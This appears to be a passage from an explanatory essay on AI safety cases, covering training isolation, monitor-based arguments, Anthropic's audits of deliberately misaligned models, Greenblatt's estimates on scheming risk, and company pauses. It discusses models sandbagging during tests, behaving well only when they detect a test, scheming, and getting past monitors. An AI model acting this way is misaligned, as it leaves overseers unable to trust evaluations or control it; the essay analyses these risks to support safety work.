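| Public release | Alignment, automatic blocking, investigations after the event |

A model's lack of capability is not one of OpenAI's main protections at any stage. OpenAI says research has not advanced enough for it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so it relies more on isolation at that stage. Training now runs without internet access, and if a model reaches the internet anyway, the system is supposed to stop the job automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, most of the delay came before anybody stopped the job, so the automatic stop probably matters more than how fast OpenAI can carry out an order.

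These arguments still depend on testing. A developer who relies on monitoring has to show that the model can't get past the monitor, which is an inability claim about a harder task. This has some advantages over a claim that the model lacks the capability for takeover. People can suggest what a malicious model might try, so the result depends less on the model producing its best plan. The developer can also improve the monitor, whereas it has little wish to make the model less capable. But if the model sandbags during testing, the developer will overestimate how well the monitor works.

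Test awareness weakens evidence about alignment even more than evidence about capability. A model can fake good behaviour just by behaving well when it detects signs of a test, whereas faking inability requires it to fail convincingly. Barnett and Thiergart observe that tempting a model to misbehave can reveal misalignment but can never provide robust evidence of alignment.

By April 2026, Anthropic had tested its auditing methods four times by deliberately training models to be misaligned and then auditing them as it would any other model. The most recent of these audits missed the problem. Anthropic had designed the flaw to be hard to find, and it would not have appeared in the way staff used models at the time. Even so, the result is a reason not to base a safety case on a clean audit alone.

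### Will developers make a strong enough case?

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to make what he called high-assurance safety cases. He meant detailed, auditable arguments that a company's AI carries a very low existential risk, perhaps less than 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He was writing about AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work, for which developers can no longer make an inability argument. If companies built such systems within four years, he thought there was less than a 20% chance that any of them would succeed in making a high-assurance safety case.

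One obstacle is security. He thought a company would have to protect its models against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which he did not expect any company to manage in time. The other is scheming. Even if all the evidence about a model's alignment turned out well, which he thought about 15% likely, he might still see a 3% chance that it was scheming. To get from there to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence that cut the risk twelvefold:

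3% / 12 = 0.25%

Monitoring and restrictions might provide a tenfold reduction, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that a competitive company could not achieve this at a cost it could bear. Earlier AI systems could help with the research. He estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add the equivalent of six years of work, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need strong safety cases themselves.

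Greenblatt also expected companies to continue without such a case, because pausing until they could produce one would probably take many years and ruin them commercially. He didn't think a relatively responsible company should pause alone, since it could use its models to reduce the risks that less careful companies create.

Greenblatt's observation that few companies had officially said it might ever be good to slow down for safety is now partly out of date. OpenAI has since paused twice, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the August pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns. Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. But one pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, far less than several years. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its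 new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited its 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held.

Anthropic's change of policy supports Greenblatt more directly. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It explained that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Greenblatt had predicted that responsible companies would reason this way.

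A better reply is that a safety case can be useful without reaching 0.25%. Writing one forces a developer to identify the weakest step in its argument, which a reviewer can then challenge, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic about the training of Opus 4 and got the report corrected. Greenblatt agreed that cases for a 5% risk were more feasible, but he expected them to have little effect on companies and thought "risk analysis" was often a better way to frame such work. He thought an argument that the risk is low matters much less if the company would go ahead anyway. OpenAI's new process at least provides for stopping, but OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is good enough, and it has not yet faced a failed review that would take years to fix.
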